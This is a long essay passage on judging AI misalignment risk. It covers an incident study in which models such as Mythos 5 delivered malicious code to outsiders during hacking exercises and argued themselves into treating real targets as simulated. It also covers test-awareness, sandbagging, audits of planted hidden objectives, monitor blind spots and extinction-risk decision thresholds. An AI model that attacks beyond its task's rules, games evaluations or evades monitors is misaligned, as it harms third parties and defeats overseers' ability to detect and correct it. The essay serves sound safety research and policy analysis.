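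Mythos 5 gave a sound judgment about an attack when interviewed, but went on to make that attack, so an interview alone would have missed the problem. The same mismatch between stated judgment and conduct appeared in six of the seven models in the main comparison, though it depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three. This is strong evidence against relying on a model's stated views instead of observing its conduct, at least on long, difficult hacking tasks, the only kind this study covered.

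### When the system recognises the test

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common such attacks were. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, which gave the model a reason to look for another way in. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. It also lists the explanation each model most often gave in its reasoning when it did not try.

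| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
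| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical difficulties, so it might attack where that is easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low as well, since 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the model ran out of room for more text.

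Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of the runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models were safer or just better at noticing what the test was for. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about this.

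If Opus 5.5 behaves well whenever it suspects a test, its 300 clean runs would show that it can recognise tests, but give little evidence of how it behaves when working for a customer. If the runs had been independent and indistinguishable from real work, they would have been reassuring, because a model that attacked in more than about 1% of runs would probably have attacked at least once.

Awareness of being tested can also make a system look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools' results were fabricated. It might have behaved better on the real internet, although the attacks broke the rules of the exercise either way. OpenAI adds that a model may recognise an alignment test and still guess wrongly which behaviour earns a reward. In some scenarios, the model's reasoning about tests and rewards became so elaborate that OpenAI's researchers struggled to tell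 whether it thought it was being tested.

Evaluators could make their tests more realistic, but capable systems pick up small clues. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an agent that the institute placed in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of a human operator.

Models sometimes say that nothing around them is real when the setting is real, so saying this is a poor excuse for what they do next. Mythos 5 did so in July, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 0.76% for how often this happened in its internal traffic. They advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model believed, or said it believed, that it was in a simulation.

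### Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers who lack natural cases of misalignment can train a model to have a hidden flaw, then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Since the researchers know the answer, they can score the audit.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting errors in the automated scoring used during AI training, even where that made its answers worse for users. Three of four teams uncovered this objective. Those three could examine the model's internal parameters and its training data, and the fourth could not. All four teams audited the same model, which had one flaw, and there was no clean model for comparison. The exercise therefore showed that an audit can succeed, but it did not establish a detection rate of 75%.

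In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) produced a much larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, promoting itself or secretly favouring a particular country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on sample conversations that displayed it and others on invented documents describing a model that had it. Many of the models confessed when asked, which a competent deceiver would not do, so the researchers also trained them not to confess, using two different methods.

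The auditor was an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each target, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every target with each set of tools.

| The auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that writes many varied text openings for the target to complete | 58.0% |
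| Conversation, plus summaries from an automated behavioural test (Petri) | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus an adjustment to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Even with the best tool, the auditor missed the behaviour in about two runs out of five, and some tools made the auditor worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence and still not help, because the auditor used the tool too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to guess correctly from the evidence. An auditor more capable than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better, but it would also have to examine more capable targets.

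The best tool's average success rate of 58% combines very different results for two groups of models. The tool succeeded 87% or 83% of the time against models that had learned their behaviour from documents, depending on how the researchers had trained them not to confess. The overall average implies that it succeeded only about 31% of the time against models trained on sample conversations. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so the way a flaw is planted can more than double an auditor's detection rate.

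This is a serious problem for applying the figures to natural misalignment, which nobody plants. Natural misalignment could arise as a side effect of rewarding a system for finishing tasks during training, as Järviniemi and colleagues suspect happened with Mythos 5. It might be easier to find than a planted flaw, because nobody has trained the system to deny it. But it might be harder to find if it has no single description that an auditor could guess, or if it appears only after hours of work on a difficult problem. AuditBench's targets are also versions of fairly small, older models, and most of their flaws are far from a capacity to cause catastrophe.

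AuditBench also doesn't measure false positives. All 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour, and the auditor is instructed to find one. An auditor that reported a flaw in every model could therefore score well. Like a scan tested only on people who have tumours, AuditBench gives success rates comparable to sensitivity but no measure of specificity.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) included clean models as well as sandbagging ones. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, which could hide a dangerous ability. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and a second team tried ten detection methods on them but could not reliably tell the two kinds apart. A little extra training on the task restored the sandbaggers' hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the clean models too, so treating any improvement as a sign of sandbagging led to false alarms. Five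 models are too few to give a precise error rate. The study still shows why clean models matter, because a method that detects every sandbagger may also flag models that are not sandbagging.

### Internal probes

If a system can fake good behaviour in a test, its internal activity may reveal more than its behaviour does. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and researchers have built tools that translate some of these into readable concepts or alter them to see what changes. In principle, these tools could detect that a model is concealing something even when its answers are faultless.

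The evidence does not yet justify that confidence in the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditor five of them, one at a time. The auditor's average success rate rose from 40% to 47% against the easiest group of targets, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. It stayed at about 34% against targets trained on sample conversations. Two widely used probes helped little with any type of target. The best methods overall relied on clever prompting and needed no access to the model's internals.

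These results concern whether a probe helps an auditor find an unknown flaw. A probe built to detect something specific, such as deception, might do better, but its builders would need examples of real deception to calibrate it, and naturally occurring cases are scarce.

### Visible reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the July incident at all without this reasoning.

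Even a complete record might not settle the diagnosis. Suppose a model reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape later models, and tried to protect goals it believed its developers wanted. If it was wrong about what they wanted, the same reasoning would preserve bad goals.

It is unclear how an assessor should score such a model. A model that tries to keep the goals its developers intended is, in one sense, well aligned. But developers rely on training to correct their mistakes, and a model that steers its own training could resist that correction while trying to do what they intended. Two careful assessors could read the same reasoning and disagree about whether the model counts as misaligned. Better monitoring would not settle this, because the disagreement is about the definition of misalignment.

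The written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When models in the incident study continued the attack, they considered possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. In the other runs, a monitor looking for signs that the model knew it was doing harm would have found none.

Mythos 5 also tended to argue itself into thinking the attack was acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. In nine out of ten answers, it treated a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was artificial, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as proof of a simulation, although the year was 2026. All the bad arguments they found favoured the conclusion that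 would let the model continue.

The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that help complete tasks. They say their evidence for this cause is indirect because they lacked details of the training. A monitor that takes the reasoning at face value will accept the model's explanation that its targets are not real. Anthropic found that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident for this reason.

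Monitoring may also get harder as AI improves. In May 2026, UK AISI published a report on how well today's oversight methods would work on more capable systems and what could weaken those methods.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Companies have no validated test to use when they decide whether to release a model, so they combine several kinds of evidence into an argument. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

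Anthropic rests the rating on eight main claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Another is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports the second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and its own alignment tests. It considers some of these lines of evidence only strong enough to show that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify more confidence than any one of them, provided that they do not share a weakness. But if models hide their dispositions well, both the current tests and the experience of earlier models could be misleadingly favourable. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that models may recognise tests more often than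 it thinks.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for the testing group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

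Similarly, a fire inspector might call a warehouse safe because it is nearly empty, while doubting that the smoke alarms work. That judgment is reasonable at the time, but it becomes outdated as the warehouse fills up. AI capabilities are growing quickly, so an assurance of safety that rests mainly on their limits must be renewed often, and each renewal requires a good test of capabilities.

That test is also becoming harder to rely on. METR later had much greater access to Anthropic's data when it reviewed a different danger, that AI could greatly speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

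In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, which makes their criticism more credible. Their agreement that the risk was low is weaker evidence, because they could not have discovered a danger that Anthropic had missed.

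### What a flag would mean

Suppose that researchers did produce a validated test, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. No existing test is known to be this good, and the numbers that follow are purely hypothetical. If *p* is the share of systems that are dangerously misaligned, the chance that a flagged system is one of them is:

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

As with the 1,000 hypothetical casualties, the result for 1,000 systems depends heavily on how common true cases are:

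| Share misaligned | Systems flagged | Flagged systems that are misaligned | Cleared systems that are misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 | 9 (8%) | 1 of 892 (0.1%) |
| 20% | 260 | 180 (69%) | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |

Doctors can use earlier disasters to estimate how common critical injuries are. For AI systems, *p* is close to the quantity forecasters have been arguing about. People who read the test correctly can therefore dismiss most flags as false alarms if they think misalignment is rare, or treat each one as an emergency if they think it is common.

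A clean result would be less reassuring if systems could recognise the test. If half of the misaligned systems recognised it and behaved well, sensitivity would fall to 45%. If 20% of 1,000 systems were misaligned, the test would clear 830, of which 110 (13%) would be dangerous, up from 2.7%. Evaluators would see only that the test was flagging fewer systems, which they might mistake for progress.

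Repeating the test helps only if its errors are independent. If 1% of systems are misaligned, a second flag from an unrelated test of the same quality would raise the chance of misalignment from 8% to 45%, but one that repeated the first test's error would leave it at 8%. Two behavioural tests built on the same simulator, or two monitors that read the same written reasoning, could easily make the same errors.

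### The case for imperfect indicators

Even with a positive predictive value of 8%, the same hypothetical test would let investigators examine 108 systems instead of 1,000 and still find nine of the ten dangerous ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a flag. If companies had to scrap every flagged model, eleven out of twelve scrapped models would have been harmless. But a false alarm that leads only to another week of investigation does little harm compared with a missed catastrophe.

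Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which its models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search had missed a set of transcripts, and the company found the fourth incident only in August, seven months after it happened. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged.

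The search turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The first stage had a positive predictive value of practically zero for misconduct, but it was still useful because a machine could check the transcripts it flagged. Finding the four known incidents is mildly encouraging, but it does not show how many unknown ones the search missed, particularly as the second stage relied on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by other Claude models.

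Some positive results also need no base rate. When a model sends malicious code to a real stranger, evaluators have observed harmful conduct and can restrict that model without estimating how many models are misaligned. They may still disagree about how to interpret the conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was probably trying to complete its task and had no further aim, so the attack is stronger evidence that giving such a model difficult work is dangerous than that it secretly wants power. A company can act on that danger without settling whether the model wants power.

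For now, good results on these tests deserve less weight than bad ones. A system that attacks in a test will attack in at least some circumstances, but one that behaves well may be safe, may have noticed the test or may have lacked an easy opportunity to attack. Evaluators can use the tests to find problems and to compare versions of a model that are similarly aware of being tested, but they have much less reason to certify a model as safe because it passed.

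Parts of the validation problem look solvable. Researchers could start to measure false alarms by adding unaltered models to a collection like AuditBench without telling auditors how many there were. But an unaltered model might still have a flaw that nobody deliberately gave it, so if an auditor reported one, the researchers would have to find out whether this was a false alarm or the first correct diagnosis. Transcripts from the incidents of 2026 could supply positive cases that nobody planted, though only a handful, and nearly all from hacking exercises.

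## Does putting extinction risk first require an accurate probability?

Doctors who lack a conclusive test still have to decide whether to treat. A rough probability is often enough, because they only need to know whether it is above the point at which treatment does more good than harm. If the same holds for AI, a government could act sensibly on estimates that differ by a factor of eight or more.

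### The treatment threshold

Two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, introduced this idea to medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has a disease, *B* the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and *H* the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The expected benefit of treatment is *pB* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*H*, so doctors should treat when:

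*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that doctors want to be almost certain a suspicious patch on the lung is cancer before they use it.

For AI, the treatment is whichever programme a government puts first, and *p* is the probability of extinction without it. If *B* is 99 times *H*, the threshold is 1%, so the programme should go first on the XPT AI experts' estimate of 3% but not on the superforecasters' 0.38%. If *B* is 9,999 times *H*, the threshold is 0.01%, and the programme should go first on either estimate.

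The calculation also works backwards. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) start from the probability, *p*, and calculate how many times worse failing to treat a real case must be than treating needlessly to justify treatment. The ratio is (1 − *p*)/*p*. In their example, a healthy woman has bacteria in her urine and a 6% chance of developing symptoms, so failing to treat a real infection would have to be about 16 times as bad as giving antibiotics needlessly. They doubt that it is, so they would wait, and they can decide this without an exact figure for either harm.

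| Estimated chance of extinction | How many times larger *B* must be than *H* |
|---|---|
| 37% | 1.7 |
| 3% | 32 |
| 0.38% | 262 |
| 1 in a million | About 1 million |
| 1 in 30 million | About 30 million |

The two XPT medians lead to different decisions only if the true ratio lies between 32 and 262. Someone confident that the ratio is well above 262 can ignore the difference between the medians. But the middle 90% of XPT's individual estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%, and few plausible ratios would lead to the same decision across that whole range.

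### Does the treatment work?

The ratio for extinction depends on how much of the loss the programme would prevent, because *B* includes only that part. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, and the programme used up money that could have saved a million lives, the ratio would be 8,000 if the programme prevented the whole loss. It would be lower if the programme prevented only some of it.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give a version of the formula that includes how well the treatment works:

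threshold = harm of treatment / (share of the risk removed × loss without treatment)

The harm here falls on everyone treated, whether or not they have the disease. The table applies the formula to AI.

| Loss compared with cost | Share of the risk removed | Threshold | Act at 0.38%? | Act at 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 100% | 1% | No | Yes |
| 100 times | 10% | 10% | No | No |
| 10,000 times | 100% | 0.01% | Yes | Yes |
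| 10,000 times | 1% | 1% | No | Yes |
| 10,000 times | 0.1% | 10% | No | No |

An error in the share of risk removed matters as much as an equal proportional error in the probability, *p*, because the priority depends on their product. A doctor can take the share of risk removed from clinical trials. There is no comparable trial of whether funding AI safety research reduces extinction risk, so a careful estimate of *p* may end up multiplied by a guess. Wilson, the naval surgeon, insisted on including the share of risk removed in the diagnosis, but most surveys of extinction risk leave it out.

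The forecasts also leave unclear how large the risk would be if nobody acted. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* used an asteroid to explain the problem. If everyone were sure that engineers would deflect it, the forecast of extinction would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection. Forecasters can calculate what an asteroid would do if nobody intervened. It is harder to say what "doing nothing" would mean for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. Some forecasters give low figures because they expect governments to step in, so a government that used those figures to justify staying out would undermine the assumption behind them.

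Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against defining a disease by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, and then counting that outcome twice. Suppose there is a 20% chance that developers build a dangerously misaligned system, and a 15% chance that such a system would kill everyone. The risk of extinction is then 3%. If an analyst enters 3% as *p* and also reduces *B* because a misaligned system would be fatal only 15% of the time, the risk wrongly shrinks to 0.45%, below a 1% threshold.

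Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If so, no value of *p* would justify restrictions as a way to prevent extinction. Another reader replied that if forecasts in this area are unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in this one either.

### What acting would cost

The harm of needless treatment depends on the programme. A research grant costs money, while a ban on publishing powerful models would restrict the people and companies who use them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes these people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a disputed guess about extinction isn't one. On this view, a policy could pass the threshold and still be illegitimate. But a government also owes people a justification for inaction if it lets companies expose them to a serious risk they never agreed to.

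Slower AI progress could also mean slower economic growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* models a planner who weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. The planner would spend heavily to reduce even a low risk, and might prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work if the risk could not be eliminated. The model assumes that extra wealth adds less and less to human welfare, which has an upper limit. Without that limit, the gains from explosive growth can be large enough to outweigh the risk of extinction, although the planner would still spend money on safety.

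Critics of the 2023 extinction statement worried most that talk of extinction would draw attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi looked for this effect in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed people news headlines about AI catastrophes, about AI's immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more.

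This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. It is weaker evidence about budgets, because a parliament can't give the same hours to two issues, even if a person can worry about both at once. Reading a few headlines is also very different from years of campaigning, which could change what journalists cover and what researchers study.

XPT participants' spending choices suggest that agreement on *p* matters less when the cost is small. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, despite the eightfold gap in their medians. They may have thought AI was short of funds compared with the other threats, so a little more money would do more good there. Since the money could go only to catastrophic risks, *H* was just the value of a similar grant for, say, nuclear safety.

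### Priority at any probability

People who give extinction risk lexical priority put any reduction in it before every other goal, rather than weighing costs and benefits in this way. Their rule applies whether the probability of extinction is 3%, 0.38% or one in a trillion, so an accurate probability seems unnecessary.

In practice the rule makes accuracy more important. Asteroids, engineered diseases and nuclear war all have some chance of ending humanity, so "extinction first" doesn't say that AI comes first. To choose between projects, its supporters have to compare how much each would reduce the risk. For example:

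| | Reduction in extinction risk | Other lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 in a billion | 1 million |
| Project B | 11 in a billion | None |

Lexical priority requires choosing B, because other lives count only as a tie-breaker. But if the estimate for B is too high by just over a tenth, the right choice under the same rule is A. Estimates of AI risk can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the ranking would mostly reflect estimation error, and a million lives would depend on it. Someone who compared expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive today would value B's advantage at eight lives and choose A under either estimate.

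A supporter could avoid the most extreme cases by adding a cut-off, so that extinction takes priority only when its probability is above, say, 1%. Extinction would then get absolute priority at an estimate of 1.1% but no special status at 0.9%, and no survey of AI risk is precise enough to distinguish the two. Rewording the question moved the public's median estimate from 2% to 1 in 30 million, which is enough to cross almost any cut-off.

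The treatment threshold is also a cut-off, but mistakes close to it do little harm. If a programme would remove the whole risk of a loss 100 times its cost, the threshold is 1%. If the true risk is 1.1% and a government decides not to act, it gives up a net benefit of only a tenth of the programme's cost. If the true risk is 3%, it gives up twice the cost. Under lexical priority, by contrast, a tiny error can do as much harm as a huge one.

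### When the stakes are astronomical

Counting everyone who might ever live can also make the probability seem unimportant. Suppose a $10 million grant would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If we count only people alive today, the grant would save eight lives in expectation, at $1.25 million each, far more than it costs to save a life with malaria nets. If humanity could otherwise have 10 million billion descendants, counting them too means the same grant would save 10 million lives in expectation, and hardly any other use of the money could match that.

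Narayanan and Kapoor compare this argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. They say the same reasoning would make extinction everyone's top priority all the time.

The comparison fits the grant better than it fits AI risk as a whole. A 1% chance of losing everyone alive today means 80 million expected deaths, which a government can take seriously without mentioning infinity or future generations. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a risk of that size would call for drastic policies, but they object that nobody has justified the 1%. The effect of a single project, by contrast, may be as small as one in a billion, which nobody could measure.

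Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it would always give up a guaranteed good for even a tiny chance of a large enough prize. Most people find this absurd, but it is hard to avoid. Imagine a series of trades, each of which lowers the chance of success by 1% of its current value and makes the prize ten times larger. Each trade looks reasonable, but after about 1,375 of them, you have exchanged a certainty for a one-in-a-million chance. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use a series like this to show that you must accept the final gamble, refuse a trade that gains an enormous amount for a very slight risk, or deny that a series of improvements is an improvement overall.

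The problem of fanaticism therefore can't settle whether the argument from future generations is sound, but it does show why that argument is a poor substitute for a diagnosis. At a probability of one in a billion, a sincere estimate looks the same as a made-up one, and an advocate for any other speculative danger could claim equally large stakes.

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the stakes are that large. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that people who survive this century still have to survive the next one. Suppose the risk of extinction is a constant *r* per century, and each century that humanity survives has the value *v*. The expected value of the future is:

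*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and later risks stay the same, the gain is *fv*, whatever the value of *r*. With a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect four more centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises that to 4.1. With a risk of 2%, the same proportional cut raises the expectation from 49 centuries to 49.1. Even removing this century's risk completely adds only one century. A higher risk does not increase the gain from a given proportional cut, because it also shortens the expected future.

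The gain becomes astronomical only if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century but 0.01% per century from then on, cutting the current risk to 18% adds 200 centuries. Some people who worry about AI expect the danger to pass, since a well-behaved superintelligence might protect humanity from everything else. But this requires forecasting the risk thousands of years from now, for which there is even less evidence than for the risk by 2100. Thorstad's result doesn't undermine the ordinary case for safety work, because one century of human life is worth a great deal.

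### Policies that suit many estimates

Governments could also look for measures that don't depend on *p*. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. For such policies, *H* is zero or less, so *p* doesn't have to reach any threshold. Fixing security flaws in hospital software might be an example, since it would protect patients from ordinary criminals and might also make the software harder for an AI system to attack.

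The UK government already tests some of its plans in a similar way. *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the government's science office (GO-Science) helped produce, describes possible futures so that officials can check how policies would hold up in each. It does not present any of them as a prediction.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers agreed with the recommendation but asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. A measure that is worth having at every level of risk may be far too weak if the risk is 10%. Better hospital software, for example, would not do much to stop a system that outwitted every government. Most of the disagreement is about measures with serious drawbacks, such as slowing development, which are worthwhile only if the danger is real. Policymakers can start with useful precautions that have few drawbacks without a good estimate of *p*, but anyone who wants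 to go further still needs one.

### Testing before treating

Doctors can also order a test before deciding whether to treat. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) extended their model to include this option, using two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold, the doctor withholds treatment, and above the upper one, the doctor treats without testing. Between them, the doctor tests and acts on the result.

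Suppose a free test could detect whether AI was on course to cause extinction, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If *B* is again 99 times *H*, the lower threshold is 0.11% and the upper one is 8.3%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.38% and someone who puts it at 3% would make opposite choices without the test, but both should now run it and follow the result.

They would agree less with a worse test. If sensitivity fell to 45% because AI systems recognised the test on half of the occasions when it mattered, the range in which testing first is worthwhile would shrink to between 0.22% and 1.6%. The person at 0.38% should then still test, but the person at 3% should act at once. Today's tests for misalignment have unknown error rates, so nobody knows where the two thresholds lie. The calculation still supports spending on better tests, particularly for people who, in Lohn's terms, have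 a low Belief and a high Plausibility, because most of their uncertainty comes from ignorance that research might reduce.

### Which warnings would change people's minds?

Emergency staff can tolerate a wrong triage tag partly because they check patients again. Reassessing AI risk in the same way would require signs that change people's estimates, and agreement on what those signs are.

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for such signs by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would greatly change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters and 11 concerned experts then rated some of the best questions, mostly in 2023. On average, the superforecasters put the risk at 0.25% and the experts put it at 17%. The table shows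 how likely each group thought some of the events were, and how much each event would multiply their estimate of the risk.

| Warning event | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: multiplier | Experts: chance | Experts: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, from voting or from moving freely | 16% | 13 | 37% | 1.9 |
| By 2030, a costly incident leads developers or experts to conclude that a top lab's AI deceived people | 32% | 3.2 | 66% | 1.1 |
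| By 2030, experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be cheap and practical to make | 39% | 1.9 | 25% | 0.8 |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive system because it sought power | 38% | 2.4 | 54% | 1.4 |
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does little | 6% | 23 | Not asked | Not asked |

The largest multipliers are misleading. One superforecaster said that the first event would raise their estimate a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, but the other seven would on average have hardly changed theirs. For every event, McCaslin and colleagues found at least one person in each group who would learn little or nothing from it. Within each group, none of the differences in informativeness between individual questions was statistically significant.

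The groups also differ on which questions are most informative. For the experts, the most informative of the 13 was whether anyone will have built a capable and well-aligned AI system by 2070, which ranked seventh for the superforecasters. The question about pathogens ranked fourth for the superforecasters and twelfth for the experts, whose average estimate of extinction would fall slightly if the event in that question happened. A government might therefore wait a long time for a sign that convinces both groups.

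The wording of the question about power-seeking also matters. Hacking is among the behaviours that could count, but only if developers then have to try to disable or destroy a system that cost over $5 million. An attack like the one by Mythos 5 in July 2026 would not count without that response.

In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters considered combinations of the first, third, fourth and fifth events in the table. Their average starting estimate was now 0.94%. It would be about ten times higher if all four events happened, and would fall by about two-thirds if none did. So even after AI had killed a million people, locked others out of their bank accounts and tried to gain power, these superforecasters' average estimate would be lower than the experts' was at the start.

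However, the two groups could agree on what to do without agreeing on a number. If the threshold were 1%, several of these events would raise the superforecasters' estimate from below the threshold to above it. The experts' estimate would stay well above 1% even after good news, at about 10% if no system had displayed power-seeking by 2050. Warning events could therefore bring the two groups to the same decision, mostly by making the superforecasters more worried.

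McCaslin and colleagues accept that people find conditional forecasts difficult. Some participants initially contradicted themselves, and nobody knows whether people would change their minds as they predicted. But the study suggests that better warning signs are possible. Its questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions on forecasting websites. Those popular questions more often concern AI's abilities than its harms, so governments that mainly track abilities and investment may be watching the less useful signs.

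### How quickly do estimates change?

Researchers can also ask the same people again. In April and May 2026, LEAP's eighth wave repeated a question from nine months earlier, which asked participants to rate on a ten-level scale how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

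These changes are modest for a period of fast progress, and they show that people can revise their forecasts without large swings. But the question was about impact, good or bad, so we can't tell from the answers whether the same people had become more afraid of extinction.

Another result from that wave shows how little time there can be for revision. Panellists predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted it would reach 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, so AI had made most of the progress expected by the end of the year within three weeks.

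Automated forecasts could be easier to keep current. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a regularly updated dashboard on which four leading AI models estimate the risk of catastrophe. On 10 September 2026, their median estimate of the risk that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030 and 12.3% by 2100. LEAP's experts had put the risk by 2100 at 5%. The models also disagreed with one another, with estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

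The models' estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 under the assumption that AI would improve faster than forecast over the next six months. A dashboard like this can be updated within days of new developments, but frequent updates don't make its estimates more accurate. Governments would also be relying on AI models to estimate how dangerous AI is, which is a weak safeguard if the models are misaligned.

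*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) goes further, proposing that such forecasts trigger regulation. An outside agency's models would have read-only access to every leading lab's code, training runs and research notes. They would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months if the lab carried on as planned. Regulators could then act before a dangerous ability appeared in a test. But they would still have to choose the probability that triggers regulation, and because disasters are rare, they would have few chances to learn whether the trigger was too sensitive.

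### Waiting for a warning

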